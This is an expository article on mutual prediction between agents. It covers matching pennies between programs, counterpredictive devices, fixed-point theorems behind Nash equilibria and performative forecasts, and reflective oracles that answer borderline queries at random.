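# Mutual prediction between AI agents and the need for randomized or hedged beliefs

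## Why two agents cannot always predict each other exactly

In mutual prediction, two or more agents each choose what to do by predicting what the others will do. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Its basic idea, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, is that a rational agent asks how to respond to others who already hold a belief about what it will do, rather than what to do given what is likely to happen. The problem is more acute for programs than for people, because one program can sometimes read another's code. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call consistent mutual prediction a central problem for agents that learn among other learners in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a theoretical work mostly from Google.

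### Matching pennies between two programs

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player, Matcher, wins a dollar if the choices agree, and the other, Mismatcher, wins if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers the case where both players are deterministic programs, whose output depends only on their code and starting state. Each has unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's source code. Since each program's choice is fixed, it seems that the other program should be able to work it out from the code.

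There are only four pairs of outputs to predict.

| Matcher's predicted output | Mismatcher's predicted output | Predicted loser | Loser's reply to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Mismatcher | Switch to tails |
| Heads | Tails | Matcher | Switch to tails |
| Tails | Tails | Mismatcher | Switch to heads |
| Tails | Heads | Matcher | Switch to heads |

Each row leads to the next, and the last leads back to the first. So for any pair of definite outputs, at least one program would change its output if both programs foresaw that pair. Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that a player cannot always figure out the other's action from its code.

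The obvious way for one program to predict another is to run it. But if Matcher runs a copy of Mismatcher, that copy runs a copy of Matcher in order to choose, which runs another copy of Mismatcher, and no copy ever returns an answer. In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore imagined machines that exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, before play. A universal computer can predict a machine whose design it has. But in a remark that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore says it cannot predict its opponents perfectly while it is playing against them.

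Programs can stop the loop by giving up determinism. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, study programs that with some small probability act without simulating the opponent, and otherwise simulate it. If that probability is one in twenty, the chain of simulations ends after twenty levels on average. In matching pennies, this would still not yield an exact prediction, because the result depends on the depth at which the chain stopped, and the real opponent makes its own random draw.

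More computing power may well let an agent predict a weaker opponent, but it does not help if both sides get it. Suppose Matcher has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any ordinary program will ever stop (no ordinary program can do this in general). Matcher can now predict every ordinary opponent, but not a Mismatcher that also has a halting oracle. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) explained that a machine that could predict such an opponent would run into a liar paradox, because the opponent could use its own oracle to find out the prediction and then do the opposite. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, discuss a related problem for players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Working out the most profitable reply to such a player can require a more powerful machine than a finite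 automaton. They found that the same kind of gap remains when the players are Turing machines, the standard model of a general computer.

### A device that does the opposite

The contradiction can arise with only one predictor. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that receives a prediction of whether it will flash red or green, then flashes the other color. A few lines of code are enough to build one. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reduce the situation to two equations. Let P be the prediction and A the action, each either 0 or 1. The forecaster needs P = A, but the box is built so that A = not-P. Together these give P = not-P, which has no solution. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) proves a version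 of this for every deterministic predictor with a fixed time limit. The proof constructs an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of that same experiment and then outputs the opposite of the first predicted bit.

Philosophers have argued about what this shows since *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) made the stronger claim that a choice can be unpredictable in principle, even in a deterministic world, and still be fully explainable afterwards. In Scriven's main case, nobody reveals a prediction. He imagines a person who knows everything the predictor knows and cares more about defying the predictor than about any difference between the options. This person repeats the predictor's reasoning, arrives at the same prediction, and does something else. The person could also choose at random among the n options, which would cut the predictor's chance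 of success to 1/n. Scriven thought it was better to work out the prediction and defy it where possible, since this leaves the predictor no chance of success.

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied to Scriven the following year in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointing out that his argument needs both parties to finish their calculations. But the predictor has to calculate what the avoider will calculate, and vice versa, so the amount of work each needs depends on how much the other does. Perhaps for any given avoider some predictor could do enough, and for any given predictor some avoider could do enough, but it does not follow that there is a pair in which both do enough against each other. Lewis and Richardson accept only the weaker result that every possible predictor has some avoider it cannot predict. Their objection seems right, and the obstacle they found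 is the same one that leaves two programs simulating each other forever.

It does not help the forecaster who faces Ismael's box. Rummens and Cuypers require the forecaster to write the prediction down at a fixed time before the action, and the box then reads it. Ismael agrees that the forecaster can have unlimited time and computing power, because the box always comes later in the chain of causes. The forecaster can even know what the box will do. If it prints 0 whenever it finds no solution, everybody, including the forecaster, can work out that the box will output 1, but the forecaster cannot print 1 without changing that output. The difficulty would disappear if the forecaster could keep its prediction from the box. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) gives the example of a prediction in a sealed envelope, which the subject opens only after the event. A prediction cannot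 be correct if it reaches a contrary agent in time for the agent to act on it. In matching pennies nobody announces a prediction, but players with access to each other's source code could work out each other's predictions if they could finish the calculation.

### Beliefs, strategies and consistent predictions

Game theory usually handles this problem by using probabilities instead of definite outputs. Suppose Mismatcher believes that Matcher will play heads with probability p. Then Mismatcher wins with probability p by playing tails and with probability 1 − p by playing heads. A best response is an action or strategy that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given its predictions about the others. Here the best response is tails if p is above one half and heads if p is below it. If p is exactly one half, both are equally good.

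A pure strategy picks one action with certainty, while a mixed strategy picks among actions with fixed probabilities. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Matching pennies has only one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose heads half the time. At any other value of p, Mismatcher has a single best response, Matcher has a single best response to that, and the cycle in the table starts again.

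The prediction that each player will choose heads with probability one half is therefore consistent, meaning that it remains correct after every agent has acted on it. If someone announced it to both programs, neither would have a reason to depart from it, although neither would have a positive reason to follow it, since heads and tails have the same expected payoff when the other player chooses each with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium of this kind if mixed strategies are allowed.

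### Where the uncertainty can enter

The "one half" in that prediction can mean quite different things, and much of the disagreement about mutual prediction is about which one it should mean.

A probability can describe the action itself, as when Matcher chooses by tossing a coin that Mismatcher cannot see. Even if Mismatcher knows all of Matcher's code, the odds stay at fifty-fifty, however much it calculates. A random-number routine does not work if its starting value is in the source code, because the routine is deterministic and the opponent can run it. Scriven noted that dice are predictable in principle and suggested a quantum device instead.

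A probability can also describe only an agent's belief. Matcher might be a deterministic program that is certain to output heads, while Mismatcher gives heads and tails equal probability because it lacks information or cannot finish the calculation. Mismatcher's belief is hedged, meaning that it gives several actions positive probability, whether or not the other agent randomizes. Meulemans and colleagues build agents that are uncertain in this way, including about their own future actions.

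Real predictors often have good reason to hedge even about deterministic programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 percent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden. The models did worse on programs that randomize, but they also made mistakes about deterministic ones, which a perfect reader would have predicted correctly. Newer models may well score higher, but this was an easy form of the problem because none of the programs predicted the model in return.

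Finally, the uncertainty can lie in the forecast, meaning the announced statement. A forecaster might make a single definite announcement, such as "50 percent green", or a randomized forecast, such as a random draw between announcing 40 percent and announcing 60 percent. Whether the draw helps depends on what the box can react to. Suppose the box flashes red whenever the announced chance of green is above 50 percent and green otherwise. If it reacts to the number drawn, the announcement will always lean the wrong way. If it has to set its light based only on the odds of the draw, an even draw will lean the right way half the time.

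A forecast can be impossible to get right even when it is a number instead of a yes or no. In Scriven's example, some of a candidate's supporters change sides as soon as a poll predicts victory. Suppose 52 percent of voters support the candidate, but supporters making up 5 percent of the electorate will desert on hearing such a prediction. Any forecast above 50 percent produces a result of 47 percent, and any forecast of 50 percent or below produces 52 percent, so no forecast is correct. Scriven attributes the failure to the jump in the voters' response at 50 percent. The theorems that guarantee a consistent prediction apply only when responses have no such jumps.

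### Games with consistent definite predictions

Not every pair of agents has to randomize. Suppose the rules of matching pennies are changed so that both players win a dollar when their choices agree and neither wins anything when they differ, which makes it a coordination game. The prediction "both heads" is now stable, because a program that expects the other to play heads does best by playing heads too. "Both tails" is stable for the same reason. "One heads, one tails" is still unstable, because either player would gain by switching.

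These predictions remain possible when agents can read each other's source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies survives when the players are programs that read each other. The proof replaces each action with a program that ignores its input and always plays that action. Two programs that always simulate each other would still run forever in the coordination game, so a consistent prediction can exist without mutual simulation ever finding it.

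The coordination game gives the agents no reason to expect heads rather than tails. If an outsider announces "both heads", the announcement gives them a reason to expect heads and so makes itself true. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues from this sort of case that a powerful predictor that shares its predictions can control an agent by choosing which of the consistent predictions to announce.

In other games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only consistent prediction is a definite one, that both players will defect. Each player either cooperates or defects. With the payoffs that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner use, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the players can read each other's code, mutual cooperation can also be a consistent prediction. Duclaux and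 colleagues discuss a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and get 3 each, and a player who switches to a program that defects gets only 1.

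## How continuity and mixing guarantee a consistent prediction

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that nobody could forecast the economy with economic theory and statistics alone, because any forecast that people took seriously would change what they did and therefore the outcome. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, published formal replies in 1954. They accepted that a public forecast may change the outcome, but showed that under fairly mild conditions at least one forecast still comes true after everyone has reacted to it. Nash's theorem about games rests on a more general version of the same argument.

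### Forecasting a single number

Let p be a public forecast of a quantity between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, and let R(p) be the actual value after people react to the forecast. The forecast is consistent if R(p) = p. Such a p is called a fixed point of R.

If R is continuous, meaning that its graph has no jumps, it must have a fixed point, a value of p where R(p) = p. Every outcome R(p) lies between 0 and 1, so the difference R(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1. The difference is also continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem it must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1.

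Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the same proof with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome runs up the side, so the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal.

No forecast was correct in Scriven's election poll because 5 percent of the electorate deserted the candidate all at once. Suppose instead that the share who desert rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 49 percent to the full 5 percent at a forecast of 51 percent. A forecast of 49.86 percent is then correct, because it drives away just over 2 percent of the electorate and so lowers the candidate's share from 52 percent to 49.86.

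*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) describes how the argument worked in the 1954 papers. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the market price of a commodity depends on the price that suppliers expect, which depends on the published forecast. If that relationship is continuous and bounded, some published forecast of the price is correct. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the hard part of social forecasting is the private prediction, which the forecaster makes without publishing.

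This was too optimistic. Palacio-Vera objects that to work out the correct public forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different correct forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) extended the question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. In that model, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

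### What happens at a jump

A threshold is the simplest response with no fixed point. Let R(p) be 1 when p is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below 1/2 is then too low, and every forecast of 1/2 or more is too high, so none matches its outcome. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, discuss a version in which the outcome at exactly 1/2 is 1, which also has no fixed point. They point out that a forecaster who keeps refitting to the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

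Thresholds like this are common wherever people act on predictions. Farina and Perdomo give the example of public schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, and students just below it are more likely to graduate than those just above.

One way to repair the threshold is to replace the jump with a steep slope. Suppose R falls in a straight line from 1 at a forecast of 0.49 to 0 at a forecast of 0.51. This function is continuous, and its fixed point is 1/2. As the sloping part narrows around 1/2, it approaches a vertical line, and the fixed point stays at 1/2. This suggests adding the vertical line to the threshold's graph, so that every value from 0 to 1 counts as a possible outcome when the forecast is exactly 1/2. R(1/2) is then a set of outcomes instead of a single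 number, and 1/2 belongs to that set.

Whether this repair is legitimate depends on what produces the outcomes. Ismael's box has no intermediate output, so adding a line to a graph will not make any definite prediction of it correct. But in matching pennies, the graph of Mismatcher's best response already includes the vertical line. The best response switches from heads to tails as the predicted probability that Matcher plays heads passes 1/2. At exactly 1/2, every mix of the two is equally good, so Mismatcher's probability of heads can take any value from 0 to 1.

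The forecaster can also do the mixing. Farina and Perdomo let it choose at random among several predictive models, which restores a form of stability even if the response is not continuous. Continuity and mixing can substitute for each other here. Another of their papers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), proves that if the response is smooth and weak enough, the forecaster can replace a suitable mixture with a single model, the average of the models in it, without losing any stability.

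### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

When several agents predict each other, a prediction consists of several numbers. In matching pennies, it is a point in a square, given by the probability that Matcher plays heads and the probability that Mismatcher does. The pencil argument does not work in a square, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem does. If a set in ordinary finite-dimensional space is non-empty, compact and convex, then every continuous function from the set to itself has a fixed point.

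A compact set here is one that is bounded and contains its own boundary. If either property is missing, a continuous function from the set to itself may have no fixed point. The function that adds 1 to every number is continuous on the whole number line, which is unbounded, and has no fixed point. The function that halves every number is continuous on the numbers above 0 and up to 1, but its only possible fixed point is 0, which lies on the boundary and outside the set.

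A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A disk is convex, and rotating it leaves its center in place, whereas a quarter turn of a thin ring, which is not convex, moves every point. The set containing only 0 and 1 is also not convex. Swapping 0 and 1, as in Ismael's box, is a continuous function on this set because there are no points in between where it could jump, but it has no fixed point. Allowing probabilities as predictions fills in the line between 0 and 1. If a predicted probability of p then leads to an actual probability of 1 − p, the prediction 1/2 is correct.

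Brouwer's theorem is not quite enough for games, because an agent that is indifferent between two actions has many best responses. In 1941 Shizuo Kakutani extended the theorem to functions that return a set of points for each input. A fixed point is now an input that belongs to its own set of outputs. *von Neumann's Minimax Theorem for Continuous Quantum Games* (2020) states the conditions. The inputs must come from a non-empty, compact, convex set, as in Brouwer's theorem. Each input's set of outputs must also be non-empty, compact and convex, and the function's graph must be closed.

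A graph is closed if y is a permitted output for x whenever inputs x₁, x₂, x₃, … approach x and corresponding permitted outputs y₁, y₂, y₃, … approach y. The threshold response shows why Kakutani's theorem requires both a closed graph and convex sets of permitted outputs.

| Outcomes possible at a forecast of exactly 1/2 | Convex? | Closed graph? | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 0 | Yes | No, since forecasts just below 1/2 lead to 1 | None |
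| 0 and 1, but nothing between | No | Yes | None |
| Everything from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |

The steep slopes also show roughly how Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's. The proof replaces the set-valued function with a sequence of continuous functions that approximate it more and more closely. This is possible because each set of permitted outputs is convex, so it contains the averages that the continuous functions have to pass through. By Brouwer's theorem, each continuous function has a fixed point. Because the domain is compact, some sequence of these fixed points converges to a point in the domain, and because the graph of the original function is closed, that point is a fixed point of the original function.

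### Nash's proof

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved in less than two pages that finite games have equilibria. He credited the mathematician David Gale with the idea of using Kakutani's theorem.

The proof starts with the set of all possible predictions, each of which gives every player's mixed strategy as a list of probabilities that add up to 1. This set is compact, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1 and can equal either. It is also convex, because the average of two lists of probabilities is another list of probabilities. The set would not be convex if it contained only pure strategies, because no pure strategy is halfway between heads and tails.

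Nash then defined a map from predictions to responses. One prediction "counters" another if it gives every player a best response to the other players' strategies in that other prediction. Suppose the prediction in matching pennies is that Matcher will play heads with probability 0.7 and Mismatcher with probability 0.2. Matcher's best response to 0.2 is tails, and Mismatcher's best response to 0.7 is also tails, so the only prediction that counters this one is "both tails". In other cases, many predictions may counter the same one.

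For any given prediction, at least one prediction counters it, because each player's expected payoff is a continuous function on a compact set and so has a maximum. Nash took this for granted. The set of countering predictions is also convex. If two of a player's strategies earn the highest possible payoff, choosing between them at random earns it too, because a player's expected payoff is the average of the payoffs from each action, weighted by the player's own probabilities.

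The graph is closed because expected payoffs change continuously with every player's probabilities. Suppose a sequence of predictions approaches P, and each is countered by the matching prediction in a second sequence that approaches Q. If Q did not counter P, some player would have a strategy that did better against P than its strategy in Q by some definite amount. By continuity, that strategy would also do better against predictions very close to P than the player's strategies in the matching predictions of the second sequence. This is impossible, because those predictions counter the ones in the first sequence.

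All of Kakutani's conditions therefore hold, and some prediction counters itself. That prediction is a Nash equilibrium.

The same reasoning applies to predictive models that influence their own data. *Performative Prediction* (2020), which predates Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey of the same title, maps each model to the models that best fit the data that result from using it. If the expected error is continuous and convex, and the set of models is compact and convex, Kakutani's theorem guarantees that some model best fits the data resulting from its own use. No such model exists for the threshold response because the data change abruptly when the prediction crosses 1/2.

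### Why each agent's mix depends on the other's payoffs

In matching pennies, both players mix half and half, which makes it hard to see where the probabilities come from. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) uses an asymmetric version that makes this easier to see. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. The base prize is u dollars, and a number k above 1 raises Row's prize for matching on Top and Left.

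| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row gets ku, Column gets u | Row gets u, Column gets 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | Row gets u, Column gets 2u | Row gets 2u, Column gets u |

As in the ordinary game, no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, so any equilibrium involves mixing. An agent will mix only if its two actions have the same expected payoff.

Let x be the probability that Row plays Top. Column expects xu + (1 − x)2u = (2 − x)u from Left and 2xu + (1 − x)u = (1 + x)u from Right. These are equal when x = 1/2, so Row plays Top half the time whatever k is. Let y be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects kyu + (1 − y)u from Top and yu + 2(1 − y)u from Bottom. These are equal when ky = 1, so Column plays Left with probability y = 1/k.

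A larger prize for Top does not make Row play Top more often, because Row's probability has to leave Column indifferent, and Column's prizes do not depend on k. If Row played Top more than half the time, Column would do best by always playing Right, and Row would never win the large prize. But when k rises, Column has to play Left less often, because otherwise Top would become the better choice for Row.

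With a base prize of $10, raising k from 2 to 8 increases Row's largest prize from $20 to $80. Column's probability of playing Left falls from 1/2 to 1/8, so Row's expected payoff rises only from $15 to $18.75, while Column's expected payoff stays at $15. People do not naturally play this way. In an experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, which Foster cites, 96 percent of the subjects in Row's position chose Top when k was 8.

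### Games without an equilibrium

Nash's theorem covers games with finitely many actions. If there are infinitely many, mixing may not be enough.

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins a dollar (they split it if they tie). No pair of definite numbers is an equilibrium, because a player who loses or ties could do better by naming a larger number. Mixed strategies do not solve this. Whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can name a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as they like. In an equilibrium each player would therefore have to expect a full dollar, but there is only one dollar to win. The game fails the compactness hypothesis because the set of actions is unbounded. If the rules cap the numbers at a million, both players naming a million is an equilibrium.

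Compactness alone does not guarantee an equilibrium if the payoffs have jumps. Sion and Wolfe published the standard example in 1957, and *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) examines it in detail. One player picks a number x from 0 to 1, and the other picks y from the same range. Player y wins a dollar from player x if y is above x by less than 1/2. Player x wins a dollar from player y if y is below x, or above it by more than 1/2. Nobody pays if y equals x or x + 1/2. The same game also describes a contest over two battlefields in which one side has a head start.

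The player who picks x can secure an average gain of at least 1/3 of a dollar by choosing 0, 1/2 and 1 with probability 1/3 each, and no strategy secures more. The other player can hold that gain to at most 3/7 of a dollar by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and no strategy holds it lower. In an equilibrium, each player makes the best reply to the other's strategy. The average gain would then be at most 1/3, because the player who picks y can hold any strategy for x to that amount, and at least 3/7, because the player who picks x can gain that much against any strategy for y. Since 3/7 is larger than 1/3, there is no equilibrium, even though both players can mix in any way they like.

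On a computer the players could choose only from a finite list of numbers, so Nash's theorem would apply again. But Aspect and Ewerhart found that the average gain in equilibrium depends on how the list divides the range. If it divides the range into an even number of equal steps (at least four), the average gain is exactly 2/5, however small the steps are. With an odd number of steps it is 3/7, and with slightly different rules for near-ties it can be 2/5, 1/3 or 1/2. On the even grids, both players sometimes pick the last number before 1/2. No such number exists without a grid, because there is always another number closer to 1/2.

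### What the theorems leave out

The theorems guarantee at least one consistent prediction, but there may be many. The coordination game has two definite equilibria and a third in which both players mix half and half. Nash noted that in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria have the same expected payoffs, but that this need not hold in other games.

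Public forecasts can have the same problem. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a hermit, a higher forecast lowers the outcome, so a continuous response can cross the diagonal only once. With trackers, it can cross several times. Suppose a forecast that each depositor will withdraw with probability p makes the actual probability 3p² − 2p³. Then forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 are all correct.

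Some of these forecasts are much more useful than others. The bank can learn what every depositor will do from a correct forecast of 0 or 1, but a correct forecast of 1/2 is no better than a coin toss for identifying who will withdraw. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster's probabilities can pass every statistical check against the outcomes they bring about and still explain none of the variation in those outcomes.

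An existence proof also may not show how to find the prediction. An obvious method is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and publish the result as the next forecast. In the gradual version of Scriven's poll, a forecast of 52 percent produces a result of 47 percent, and a forecast of 47 percent produces 52 again, so this method never reaches the consistent forecast of 49.86 percent. The philosopher Roger Buck thought that the 1954 theorem depended on such corrections converging. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani replied that he had misunderstood it. The theorem requires only continuity, and the forecast exists whether or not repeated correction leads to it.

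A forecaster predicting a single number can do better by repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. If a forecast of 50 percent produces a lower result, some consistent forecast lies below 50, so the forecaster next tries the middle of that range. Ten trials narrow the range about a thousandfold, provided that voters react to the tenth poll as they did to the first. No such simple search is available with many agents, and finding an equilibrium can be impractically slow even for a computer that knows all the payoffs. Perdomo points out that the 1954 papers did not address how to find a correct forecast efficiently. Forecasters can now do this even without continuity if they randomize.

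As in ordinary matching pennies, agents may have no incentive to stay at a consistent prediction. In the asymmetric game, Column loses nothing by playing Left every time, but the prediction would then be wrong and Row would want to switch to Top.

A forecaster may even gain by moving away from a consistent forecast. Forecasters often earn rewards under a proper scoring rule, which gives honest forecasts the best expected score when forecasts do not affect events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that when forecasts do affect events, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions. Suppose that a forecast of p makes an event happen with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and that the forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between p and the result (1 if the event happens,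 0 if it does not). The only consistent forecast is 1/2, with an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who announces that the event is certain is overconfident, because it then happens only 90 percent of the time, but the expected penalty is just 0.1.

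## The view that the agents' actions must be random

A reflective oracle is a device that any program can query about what any other program will do, including programs that query the same oracle. Matching pennies shows that such a device cannot always give definite answers that come true, but Fallenstein and colleagues proved that it can exist if it may answer some borderline questions at random. This is the strongest case for putting the uncertainty into what agents do, because agents that use the oracle know the exact probabilities of each other's actions, choose the best action given those probabilities, and still act at random in games like matching pennies.

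### What the oracle may answer

The programs in this construction are ordinary computer programs with unlimited time and memory and two extra instructions. One tosses a coin with any chosen rational probability of heads, and the other queries the oracle. A query consists of a program M and a threshold p between 0 and 1. M must be certain to stop and return either 0 or 1, and M may itself query the oracle. Roughly, the oracle answers 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if not.

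The oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every query:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle always answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle always answers 0.

The oracle may answer at random, with any odds, only when the probability is exactly p, because neither condition applies then. Its answers are independent, so a program that repeats such a query may get a different answer the second time.

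A program can use the oracle to estimate the probability of another program's output to any accuracy, by querying a series of thresholds that each halve the remaining range. If a threshold equals the exact probability, the oracle answers randomly, but either answer keeps the correct value at the edge of the remaining range. The program still cannot predict what the other program will return on a particular run.

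### A program that contradicts the oracle

The hardest case for the oracle is a program built like Ismael's box. Let L be a program that queries the oracle about L itself, with threshold 0.5, and returns the opposite of the answer. (A program can refer to its own code, by a standard theorem in computability theory.) As with the box, no definite answer can be right.

Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so that L returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, but then 1 − x would be 0. If 1 − x were below 0.5, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, but then 1 − x would be 1. So x must be 0.5. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that every reflective oracle has to answer this query with even odds.

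The odds are different at other thresholds, for example if the program queries whether it returns 1 with probability greater than 0.3 and again returns the opposite of the answer.

| Probability that the oracle answers 1 | Probability that the program returns 1 | What the two conditions then require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always answer 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Always answer 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Any odds |
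| 1 | 0 | Always answer 0 |

Only the row with 0.7 is consistent. In that row, the oracle mostly answers 1 when asked whether the program returns 1 with probability more than 0.3, and the program does so with probability exactly 0.3. Fallenstein and colleagues read an answer of 1 as "at least p" and an answer of 0 as "at most p", so both answers are true when the probability is exactly p.

Repeating the query does not help the program. If it makes the same query three times and returns the opposite of the majority answer, it returns 1 with probability 0.3 when x, the probability that the oracle answers 1, is about 0.64. With more repetitions, the program's probability of returning 1 changes more steeply with x, but it remains continuous, so some value of x always makes it 0.3.

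### Why a reflective oracle exists

The same oracle has to work for every program at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists by using the same fixed-point argument as Nash, applied to an infinite list of probabilities. The list contains the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query and the probability that each program returns 1.

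The proof maps each list to a set of revised lists. The revised answer to the query about program M and p is 1 if the list gives M a probability above p, 0 if it gives M a probability below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if it gives exactly p. The revised probability for a program comes from looking one step ahead. For example, if the next step is a coin toss or an oracle query, the revised probability is the average of the list's values for the two possible continuations, weighted by the chance of each.

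Each query therefore has the same graph as the threshold response with its vertical line filled in. The set of revised lists is always nonempty and convex, and the graph is closed. Kakutani's theorem covers only finite lists, but Ky Fan extended it to infinite ones in 1952. Fan's version implies that some list is among its own revisions, and that list describes a reflective oracle. The proof would fail if the oracle had to answer borderline queries with a definite 0 or 1, because the set of permitted answers would then have a gap between 0 and 1.

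### An agent that makes one query

To build an agent, Fallenstein and colleagues start with a world program, which simulates everything in the agent's environment and returns an outcome. In their example, the agent receives $20 if it chooses action 0 and $15 if it chooses action 1. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1 for the agent, say 1 for $20 and 0.75 for $15.

A second program, E, compares the two actions. It runs the world once with the agent's output replaced by 1, and once with it replaced by 0. It subtracts the second utility from the first, adds 1 and divides by 2, then tosses a coin that returns 1 with the resulting probability. Over all the random events in the world, if U₁ and U₀ are the expected utilities of the two actions, the probability that E returns 1 is

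(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2.

The probability that E returns 1 is above 1/2 if action 1 is better, below 1/2 if action 0 is better, and exactly 1/2 if they tie. The agent therefore needs only one query. It asks the oracle whether E returns 1 with probability greater than 1/2 and takes the answer as its action. In the example, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent gets $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare the first two, then compare the better one with the third, and so on.

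The world may contain other agents of the same kind. Programs that simulate each other run forever, but each of these agents makes one query and stops, so E can safely run a world that contains them.

E replaces only this agent's output and leaves any copies of the agent unchanged. This is what philosophers call causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by what it causes. Two agents that reason this way defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if their code is identical, unlike the programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves.

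### From oracles to Nash equilibria and back

Suppose several of these agents play a game. Let sᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to agent i's query. Agent i follows the oracle's answer, so sᵢ is also its mixed strategy. When agent i's comparison program runs the world, the other agents in it make their own queries and get independent answers. The program therefore compares the expected payoffs of agent i's actions when the others play their actual mixed strategies.

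The oracle's two conditions require sᵢ to be 1 if action 1 has the higher expected payoff and 0 if action 0 does, and allow any value if the two payoffs are equal. These requirements are the definition of a best response, so the agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle meets its conditions on the agents' queries. A reflective oracle meets them on all queries, so agents that share one always play a Nash equilibrium.

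Suppose action 1 in matching pennies is heads. Matcher's comparison program then returns 1 with the probability that Mismatcher plays heads, and Mismatcher's returns 1 with the probability that Matcher plays tails. Since the only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time, every reflective oracle must answer both queries with even odds.

The probabilities can be unequal in other games. In the asymmetric version of matching pennies, where Row's large prize is eight times the base prize, Column has to play Left with probability 1/8. Column's program neither contains nor calculates this number. Its query only compares Left with Right, and because the two tie, the query alone would let the oracle answer with any probability. But with any probability other than 1/8, one of Row's actions would be strictly better, and the cycle of best responses would start again.

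Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of a game with a finite table of rational payoffs comes from some reflective oracle. If the oracle answers each agent's query with that agent's equilibrium probability, these answers meet the two conditions by the argument above. Fallenstein and colleagues also prove a stronger existence theorem, which shows that with these answers fixed, the rest can be filled in so that they meet the conditions too. In the coordination game, one oracle makes both agents play heads, another makes both play tails, and a third makes both choose at random. The definition doesn't favor any of these oracles.

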